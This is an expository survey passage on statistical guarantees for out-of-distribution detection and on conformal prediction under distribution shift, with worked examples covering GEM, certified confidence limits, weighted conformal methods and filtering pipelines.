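With $\gamma=1$ and $C=2$, the OOD density is at most 0.02 at a distance of 0.01 from an ID input. Small regions around the training examples therefore contain few OOD inputs, but they are no longer completely free of them.

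If the ID density is smooth instead, few ID inputs lie close to OOD inputs. The learner estimates the ID density and accepts only regions where that density is high enough, which causes few false alarms. Either assumption rules out the tiny hole from the earlier example. Because neither assumption requires a gap, these results partly resolve the question about near-OOD detection that Fang and colleagues left open.

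If the ID support is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then it contains everything inside a rubber band stretched around the training examples. Accepting only the inputs inside the band therefore produces no misses. This works well in one dimension. In two dimensions, however, the support could be a disc with nearly all its probability on the rim. The band then forms a polygon that touches the rim only at the training examples, so almost every new ID input falls outside it. Accepting the thin slivers between the polygon and the rim would be risky, because the true support might end at the polygon's edge, with OOD inputs just beyond it.

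If the ID distribution has a convex support and a density, the rim of the support has zero probability, and the band expands to include nearly all the probability as the number of examples grows. But the probability can be concentrated in an arbitrarily thin ring just inside the rim, so for any fixed number of examples there is a distribution on a disc for which the band misses much of the probability.

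All the positive results require the learner to know something in advance, such as the gap or the smoothness constants. The learner cannot determine the gap from ID data alone, because it depends on the OOD inputs. The gap must also exist in the space where the detector measures distance. In Li and colleagues' three-class experiment, the features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, so a gap between the photographs would not have helped.

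Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, and because users do not face the worst possible domain. They acknowledge that their theory does not explain how well detectors perform across varied benchmarks.

### Guarantees from Gaussian features

A stronger assumption gives an explicit formula for the score. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, assume, as Lee and colleagues did for the Mahalanobis score, that the features of every class are Gaussian with a shared covariance. If the classes are equally common, the negative log-density of the features is, up to a constant,

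$$s(x) = -\log\sum_c e^{-D_c/2},$$

where $D_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class $c$. This score is called GEM. It has the form of an energy score, with $-D_c/2$ in place of the logits. For the earlier two-class example, the point (4, 0) has squared distances of 4 and 9, which gives a GEM score of 1.92. The Mahalanobis score uses only the smaller distance, and half of it is 2.

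When the Gaussian model is correct, GEM ranks inputs exactly by density, while the Mahalanobis score does so only approximately. The difference hardly matters in practice, because GEM is always within $\log K$ of half the Mahalanobis score. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 was 57.03% for GEM and 57.01% for the Mahalanobis score. On CIFAR-10, GEM's FPR95 was 37.2%, worse than the ordinary energy score's 33.0%.

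The paper also proves bounds on how well GEM separates ID from OOD inputs, under the further assumption that the OOD features are Gaussian with the same covariance. It studies the average of $e^{-s(x)}$, which is higher for more typical inputs. For OOD inputs, this average tends to zero as their mean moves away from every class mean, but this does not directly limit the miss rate. The miss rate is at most the OOD average divided by the cut-off for $e^{-s(x)}$. With hundreds of features, typical ID values are so small that the cut-off is tiny too, and the resulting limit can easily exceed 100%.

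The bound on the difference between the ID and OOD averages is an upper bound, so the averages must be close when the means are close. It does not guarantee a large difference when the means are far apart. In the paper's simulations, FPR95 rose with the number of features and the number of classes, even when the distance between the means stayed the same.

### Certified limits on confidence

Other methods provide guarantees by limiting a classifier's confidence instead of modelling its features. Some counter the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues found in ReLU networks far from the training data. CCU, an early remedy, attaches density models of ID and OOD data to the classifier, and its predictions provably approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the training data.

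For images, this guarantee mostly covers inputs that cannot occur. Pixel values have a fixed range, so no photograph can lie arbitrarily far from the training data. A photograph of an aeroplane lies in the same bounded space as the cat and dog photographs, and CCU gives no useful guarantee for images close to the training data.

A different type of guarantee covers small changes to an OOD image. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, use interval bound propagation to find the highest confidence that any such change could produce:

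1. Give each pixel a lower and an upper limit, for example its value plus or minus 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Calculate limits for every unit in the next layer, using the combination of input limits that makes the unit's output lowest or highest.
3. Repeat this through the network to get upper limits on the differences between logits, and convert them into an upper limit on the confidence.

For example, suppose a ReLU unit computes $2a-b$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output lies between $0.8-0.3=0.5$ and $1.2-0.1=1.1$. These bounds are always valid, but they become loose in deep networks because each step ignores the relations between units.

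GOOD trains a network to keep these upper limits on confidence low on a large set of auxiliary outliers. In one example, it guaranteed that a CIFAR-10 network's confidence would stay below 22.7% for every image within 0.01 of a chimpanzee picture at each pixel. The lowest possible confidence is 10%. An Outlier Exposure network also had low confidence on the original picture, but a change too small to notice made it overconfident.

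The certificate matters because a failed attack shows only that one search did not find a harmful change. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) broke two earlier defences with better attacks. They also point out that GOOD needs fairly shallow networks, which limits its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 91%, and does not scale to ImageNet.

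Their own method, ProoD, certifies only a separate binary network that estimates $\pi(x)$, the probability that $x$ is ID. The combined prediction is

$$p(y\mid x) = \pi(x)\,p(y\mid x,\text{ID}) + \frac{1-\pi(x)}{K}.$$

Because $p(y\mid x,\text{ID})$ cannot exceed 1, the confidence is at most

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\pi(x) + \frac1K.$$

If $\pi$ is at most 0.2 throughout the neighbourhood of an image and there are ten classes, the confidence there is at most 28%. This bound holds for any network used as the main classifier. ProoD also avoids overconfidence far from the data by making all the output weights of the binary network negative. ReLU activations are never negative, so the binary network's logit falls as they grow.

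Each certificate covers one image and its neighbourhood. If the limit on confidence for an OOD image is below the detector's threshold, the detector flags every image in that neighbourhood. But an image of a new kind of object may have a limit of nearly 100%, which is too high to be useful. Bitterwolf and colleagues found low limits on OOD datasets absent from training, but the proof doesn't guarantee this experimental result. Both methods also need a large set of outliers for training.

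### Controlling misses with labelled examples

With labelled examples of the future OOD inputs, the ranking argument behind conformal p-values can limit misses directly. Sort the scores of $n$ such examples from lowest to highest, set $\tau$ to the $k$-th lowest, and flag every input with a score of at least $\tau$, where

$$k = \lfloor \beta(n+1)\rfloor.$$

If a new OOD input is exchangeable with these examples, its score falls below $\tau$ with probability at most $k/(n+1)$, which is at most $\beta$. With 99 examples and a 5% limit, $\tau$ is the fifth-lowest score. With the same limit and fewer than 19 examples, $k$ is zero, so the detector must flag everything.

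Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tested this rule on two existing systems that detect fire and smoke in photographs. Both systems had trained on pictures of fire, so fire is not OOD in the usual sense, but the calculation is the same. With each system's most confident detection as the score, a fixed threshold of 0.5 missed 17.3% of fire and smoke images with one system and 8.4% with the other. Calibrated thresholds met the miss-rate targets of 10%, 5% and 1% on average over 200 random splits of the data.

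Across the two systems and three ways of scoring an image, the false-alarm rate rose from between 1.2% and 3.0% at the 5% target to between 6.7% and 21.9% at the stricter 1% target. In some of the missed images, the system had detected nothing, so they could be caught only with a threshold of zero.

The guarantee covers the mixture of OOD inputs in the calibration set, not each kind separately. At the 5% target, the two systems missed 8.2% and 8.6% of the images that showed only smoke. The overall rate stayed below 5% because images with flames were easier to detect. If a camera's images mostly showed faint smoke, the miss rate would exceed the target, and the guarantee would not cover a kind of fire absent from the calibration set.

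Labelled examples of both ID and OOD inputs can be used to check whether a single threshold can limit both errors. The ID examples give the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within $\alpha$, and the OOD examples give the highest threshold that keeps misses within $\beta$. If the first is below the second, any threshold between them that the user fixes in advance satisfies both limits on average over calibration sets.

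## Whether prediction sets keep their coverage on unfamiliar inputs

Conformal methods can also guarantee coverage, the probability that a prediction set or interval contains the true answer. Like the false-alarm guarantee, this one requires new inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, so it does not extend to OOD inputs.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction starts with a trained model and $n$ labelled calibration examples kept out of training. For a classifier, the steps are:

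1. Choose a score $u(x,y)$ that is high when label $y$ fits input $x$ badly. A common choice is $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of $y$.
2. Compute the score of each calibration example with its true label.
3. Let $t$ be the $k$-th lowest of these scores, where $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$.
4. For a new input, return every label that scores at most $t$:

$$C(x)=\{y : u(x,y)\le t\}$$

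With 99 calibration examples and a 90% target, $t$ is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every label with at least 20% probability. A picture with 95% probability for dog and 5% for cat gets the set "dog", while one with 60% for dog and 40% for cat gets "dog or cat".

For regression, the usual score is the absolute error $|y-\mu(x)|$, and the method returns the interval $\mu(x)\pm t$. If $t$, the 90th lowest of 99 errors, is 3 metres, a predicted distance of 20 metres becomes a range of 17 to 23 metres.

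By the same ranking argument as for conformal p-values, the score of the new example's true label is among the $k$ lowest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

In a small example from *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (Flechsig and Pilz, 2025), a model used height and weight to sort people into four classes by sex and whether they were overweight. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 95% coverage target, each prediction set included every class to which the model gave a probability of at least 17.4%. Of the sets for 3,000 new people, 95.1% contained the right class. For one woman just below the overweight limit, the model gave 62.5% to "overweight woman" and 26.4% to her true class, so her set contained both.

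### Scaling intervals with a learned variance

A single threshold $t$ makes every regression interval equally wide. If the model also estimates a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, from a variance head or an ensemble, the score can be $|y-\mu(x)|/\sigma(x)$, and the interval becomes

$$\mu(x)\pm t\,\sigma(x).$$

With $t=2$, an input with $\sigma=0.5$ gets an interval of ±1, and one with $\sigma=3$ gets ±6.

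Average coverage on exchangeable data holds even if $\sigma$ is wrong, because the ranking argument works for any score. But a wrong $\sigma$ can make coverage uneven. Suppose errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 on half the inputs and 4 on the other half. With the correct $\sigma$, a 90% target gives $t\approx1.64$ and 90% coverage on both halves. If the model predicts $\sigma=1$ everywhere, $t$ rises to about 5.1. Coverage is then almost 100% on the easy half and 80% on the hard half, which averages 90%. If the model swaps the two standard deviations, coverage on each half is the same as with $\sigma=1$ everywhere, but the intervals on the easy half are four times as wide.

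Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage at every individual input and still return useful prediction sets. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, cite proofs that any method with such a guarantee must return intervals of infinite average length at practically every input. The calibration data will almost never include a label for the exact photograph being classified. Methods can guarantee coverage within groups, such as day and night pictures, but Wang and colleagues point out that the standard guarantee requires defining the groups in advance.

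### OOD scores inside conformal prediction

Novello and colleagues tested whether OOD scores also make good conformal scores. They first made each score depend on the label. The Mahalanobis score for label $y$, for example, became the distance to the mean of class $y$, and the nearest-neighbour score became the distance to the closest training example that the network had assigned to $y$. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 2,000 images for calibration and 8,000 for testing. The average number of labels per set was as follows:

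| Score | 95% target | 99% target | 99.5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.03 | 1.73 | 2.44 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.04 | 1.47 | 1.85 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.01 | 1.48 | 2.57 |
| ReAct | 1.03 | 1.98 | 3.75 |
| ODIN | 1.14 | 5.82 | 7.15 |

The Mahalanobis score did better than softmax at the two stricter targets because it gave smaller sets, which are more informative at the same coverage. ODIN did much worse. The differences at 99.5% are uncertain because only about ten of the 2,000 calibration scores determine that threshold.

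All the test images came from CIFAR-10, so the experiment doesn't show how the sets behave on OOD inputs. The method also removes information that would be useful for such inputs, because it converts the label scores into softmax-like proportions, which don't change if every distance increases by the same amount. An aeroplane at distances of 101 and 104 from "dog" and "cat" would therefore get the same set as a dog at distances of 1 and 4.

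Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, keep this kind of information by multiplying the conformal score by a factor $G(x)$ that falls as the energy $E(x)$ rises:

$$G(x)=\frac1b\log\big(1+e^{-b\,E(x)}\big)$$

Here $b$ is a positive setting. Multiplying the score by $G(x)$ is the same as using the original score with a threshold of $t/G(x)$, so the threshold varies with the input, just as a learned variance changes the width of an interval. In one example, two CIFAR-100 images had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.998 but energies of −32.5 and −14.1. The second image's threshold is about 2.3 times as high, so its prediction set can include more labels.

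With a 95% coverage target on CIFAR-100, this reduced the average set from 6.9 to 6.5 labels for one standard conformal score and from 8.2 to 6.2 for another. With a 90% target, it made almost no difference. When a model trained on ImageNet was given a brain scan, the set became much larger. The larger set is a useful warning, but it still doesn't contain the correct label, because ImageNet has no class for brain scans.

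### How coverage fails

A prediction set made up of known labels cannot contain a new class. If 10% of inputs belong to new classes and the sets cover 90% of the others, overall coverage is $0.9\times0.9=81\%$. Even if every set contained all the known labels, coverage would be only 90%.

Coverage can fall below its target even if the data are exchangeable. In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study problems such as face recognition, with so many classes that some have not yet appeared. They prove that coverage can fall below the target by up to the probability of a new label. In one of their examples, that probability is still 50% after 100 observations, so coverage cannot exceed 50% even though the target is 90%.

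Under covariate shift, a prediction set can still contain the correct answer, but the model's errors may be larger than on the calibration data. For example, if Gaussian errors are twice as large at night as by day, an interval that covers 90% of answers by day covers only 59% at night.

Tibshirani and colleagues found a similar loss in 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. Across 5,000 random splits of the data, 90% intervals averaged 90.2% coverage on ordinary test examples. When certain values of two of the five input variables were over-represented in the test set, coverage fell to 82.2%. The intervals were no wider than before, so their width did not reveal the problem.

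### Weighting the calibration data

Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee for shifts that change how common different inputs are but not how labels depend on inputs. Let $p(x)$ be the density of calibration inputs and $q(x)$ the density of new inputs. Each calibration example gets the weight

$$w(X_i)=\frac{q(X_i)}{p(X_i)}.$$

For a new input $x$, the threshold is the lowest $t$ that satisfies

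$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,u_i\le t} w(X_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i)+w(x)}\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $u_i$ is the score of calibration example $i$. If no calibration score is high enough, the threshold is infinite, and the method returns every possible answer.

Suppose a street camera's calibration set has 80 day pictures and 20 night pictures, but 80% of new pictures come from the night. Each day picture gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each night picture gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. A common formula for the effective sample size is

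$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}=\frac{100^2}{325}\approx31.$$

The 100 pictures are therefore worth only about 31 unweighted ones, and coverage will vary more from one calibration set to another.

On the aircraft data, weighting with the true ratio raised average coverage from 82.2% to 90.8%. When the ratio was unknown, Tibshirani and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from unlabelled new inputs. Average coverage was then 91.0%. However, the data had only five input variables, which made the ratio much easier to estimate than it would be for images.

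The most powerful OOD detector would rank inputs by the same ratio, $q(x)/p(x)$. The inputs that are easiest to recognise as OOD therefore have the highest weights, and weighting gives the least useful answers for them. In the camera example, the calibration weights add up to 100. With a 90% target, any new input with a weight above about 11 gets an infinite interval.

If the calibration set contains only daytime pictures, $p(x)$ is zero for night pictures and the ratio is undefined. *KMM-CP* (2026), a recent version of the method, also requires the calibration distribution to cover the test inputs. In the aircraft experiment, one classifier sometimes assigned a probability of exactly 1 to "new", which implies an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped the probability at 0.99. Such a cap can produce finite intervals where there are no calibration data to justify them.

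Weighting can also correct for changes in class frequencies, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. But it can't correct for a new class, because the calibration data contains no examples of that class to weight.

The largest ratio can overstate the loss of data. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case where the ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. Any bound based on the largest ratio treats the calibration set as about 21 times smaller. But by the formula above, the effective sample size falls by less than a quarter, because the high-ratio region is tiny.

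When calibration inputs have no labels, Flechsig and Pilz use the model's own predictions as labels. The resulting set contains the predicted label with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and that label is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, so coverage is at least $1-\alpha-\epsilon$. In the height-and-weight example, the model was 88.7% accurate, which gives a bound of 83.7%, and the measured coverage was 86.8%. An engineer could calibrate on unlabelled night pictures this way, but would need to know the model's error rate at night to compute the bound.

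### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, limit the loss of coverage without assuming a particular kind of shift. Each calibration example gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data. They prove that

$$\Pr\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha-\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all the scores and the one that results from swapping example $i$ with the new example. If the examples are independent, $d_i$ is at most $2\delta_i-\delta_i^2$, where $\delta_i$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of those two examples.

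In the earlier case with 10% new-class inputs, $\delta_i$ is 0.10 for every calibration example. The bound then allows coverage to fall by up to 19 points, so it guarantees only 71%, while actual coverage is 81%. A simpler argument gives a higher guarantee when all the calibration examples come from one distribution. The probability of any event, including a miss, then changes by at most 0.10, so coverage is at least 80%. If every new input belongs to a new class, $\delta_i$ is 1 and neither argument guarantees any coverage.

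The bound is more useful for gradual drift. Suppose the distance $\delta_i$ grows by 0.0001 for each step back in time. With 1,000 equally weighted calibration examples, the bound on lost coverage is about 10 percentage points. If the weight instead falls by 1% with each step back, the bound is about 2 points. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long period, while the coverage of weighted intervals stayed close to it.

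Lower weights reduce the effective sample size and often widen the intervals. Setting all the weights to zero prevents any loss of coverage but makes every interval infinite. The distances are also unknown in practice, so users have to judge in advance which examples are likely to resemble the next one. But the bound depends only on changes in the scores, so a new background that doesn't affect the model's errors doesn't reduce the guaranteed coverage.

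### Empty sets and a label for new classes

A conformal classifier can also return an empty set when no known class fits. BCOPS, a method introduced by Guan and Tibshirani (2019) in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, treats inputs with empty sets as outliers. It trains classifiers to produce the conformal scores.

A simple way to build such sets is to test each class separately, using only calibration examples of that class. If an aeroplane gets conformal p-values of 0.01 for "dog" and 0.004 for "cat", a method with a 5% level rejects both and returns an empty set. A real dog gets an empty set at most 5% of the time, because its set contains "dog" with probability at least 95%. This holds even if dogs become more or less common, as long as new dogs resemble the calibration dogs. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms, but not how often an aeroplane gets the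 set "dog". Guan and Tibshirani also estimate the share of outliers that a method detects, but they need further assumptions to prove that the estimate is consistent.

Whether a prediction set can be empty depends on the score. In Flechsig and Pilz's example with four classes, the largest probability is always at least 25%, which is above the 17.4% threshold, so the set is never empty. If the score is the distance to each class mean, an input far enough from every mean can get an empty set.

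An empty set can signal a new class, but it never contains the true label. Xie and colleagues restore coverage with an extra label, the "joker", which stands for every class not yet seen. Adding it to every set would be uninformative, so they leave it out when new classes are sufficiently rare. If $M_1$ classes have appeared exactly once among $n$ examples, the p-value for the hypothesis that the next class is new is

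$$\frac{M_1+1}{n+1}.$$

With 999 examples and 29 classes that have appeared only once, the p-value is 3%. If the allowed error rate is 10%, the method can use 3 points for leaving out the joker and the other 7 for choosing among known labels, and total coverage is still at least 90%. With 99 such classes, the p-value would be 10%, and the same error rate would require the joker in every set. A second version also uses the features of the new input, which can lower the p-value if the input does not resemble the examples of rare classes.

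The guarantee assumes that new classes keep appearing as they did in the past. That may be reasonable for face recognition, where unfamiliar people arrive regularly, but not for the cat-and-dog network, which has thousands of examples of both classes. For that network $M_1$ is zero, so the p-value is tiny and the method can leave out the joker. If aeroplane images then start to arrive, they are not exchangeable with the earlier data, and the guarantee no longer applies.

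### Filtering before predicting

A common pipeline first filters inputs by an OOD score, then returns conformal sets only for the inputs it accepts. Even if every input is ID, a conformal threshold calibrated on all ID examples no longer gives an exact guarantee of 90% coverage among accepted inputs.

Suppose the filter flags 5% of ID inputs. The guarantee limits misses to 10% of all ID inputs, but in the worst case they all fall among the 95% that the filter accepts, so the miss rate there could be 10/95, or about 10.5%. If the filter flagged half of the ID inputs, the miss rate among the accepted ones could be 20%. Filters often remove the hardest inputs, which would raise coverage among the rest, but this isn't guaranteed.

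The solution is to fix the filter before calibration and calibrate only on the examples that pass it. Accepted calibration examples and accepted new ID inputs have then passed the same filter, so they are exchangeable. This is a simple case of Mondrian conformal prediction, which Barber and colleagues describe as dividing examples into groups and assuming exchangeability within each group. If 950 of 1,000 calibration examples pass, the 90% threshold is the 856th lowest of their conformal scores.

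This correction does not cover OOD inputs that the filter misses. Suppose 10% of inputs belong to new classes, and the filter has a power of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It accepts 85.5% of all inputs as genuine ID inputs and another 4% as missed OOD inputs. New classes therefore make up 4/89.5, or 4.5%, of what it accepts, and coverage among accepted inputs is

$$0.90\times0.955\approx86\%.$$

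This is better than the 81% without a filter. With a power of 95%, coverage would be 89.5%. But if the filter missed every new-class input, those inputs would make up 10.5% of the accepted ones and coverage would be 80.6%, slightly worse than without a filter.

In the 60% example, raising the conformal target to about 94.2% would bring average coverage back to 90%, but choosing that target requires knowing how common new classes are and how many of their inputs the filter misses. The set for a missed aeroplane still cannot contain "aeroplane", so the increase comes only from covering more known-class inputs.

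The filter can also miss inputs from known classes whose appearance has changed, such as the foggy dog picture whose features fall in the cat cluster. The conformal set for that picture may contain only "cat", and better calibration on clear pictures would not change this.

### Widening predictions with distance

Chen and Ferson use distance to widen the prediction instead of rejecting the input. For each calibration example, they measure how far the predicted distribution is from the observed answer. They then fit upper and lower curves for this discrepancy as a function of the input's Mahalanobis distance from the training data. The method uses the upper curve for inputs farther out than any training example and the midpoint of the two curves for closer inputs. The result is a probability box, a pair of bounds on the cumulative distribution, wide enough to include every distribution within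 the estimated discrepancy.

On eight standard regression datasets, the boxes contained 100% of the true answers for both ID and OOD inputs. Their breadth was often very large. The following figures are multiples of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the answers in each dataset:

| Dataset | Breadth on ID inputs | Breadth on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| Boston housing | 1.45 | 2.30 |
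| Concrete | 2.49 | 13.0 |
| Power plant | 65.4 | 75.0 |
| Ship propulsion | 235 | 242 |

The percentile range has a breadth of 1 and contains 90% of the dataset's answers without using any inputs, so full coverage with a breadth of 242 does not show that the predictions are useful. Distance also made little difference on the ship-propulsion data, where the boxes were almost as wide for ID inputs as for OOD inputs. The yacht results are more encouraging because the boxes were much narrower and still widened on OOD inputs.

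The test also favours the method, because it defines OOD inputs by the same Mahalanobis distance that widens the boxes. A shift that changes the answers without increasing this distance would not widen the boxes. The method also has to extrapolate the upper curve beyond the calibration data, where the true errors could grow faster than the curve.

If there is a known limit on how fast the answer can change, the distance from a new input to a training example gives a provable interval for the new answer. Suppose the answers have no noise and change by at most 2 units for each unit of distance. If a training example 3 units away has the answer 10, the new answer must be between 4 and 16. Training data can show that a proposed limit is too low, but they cannot prove that it holds in regions without data.
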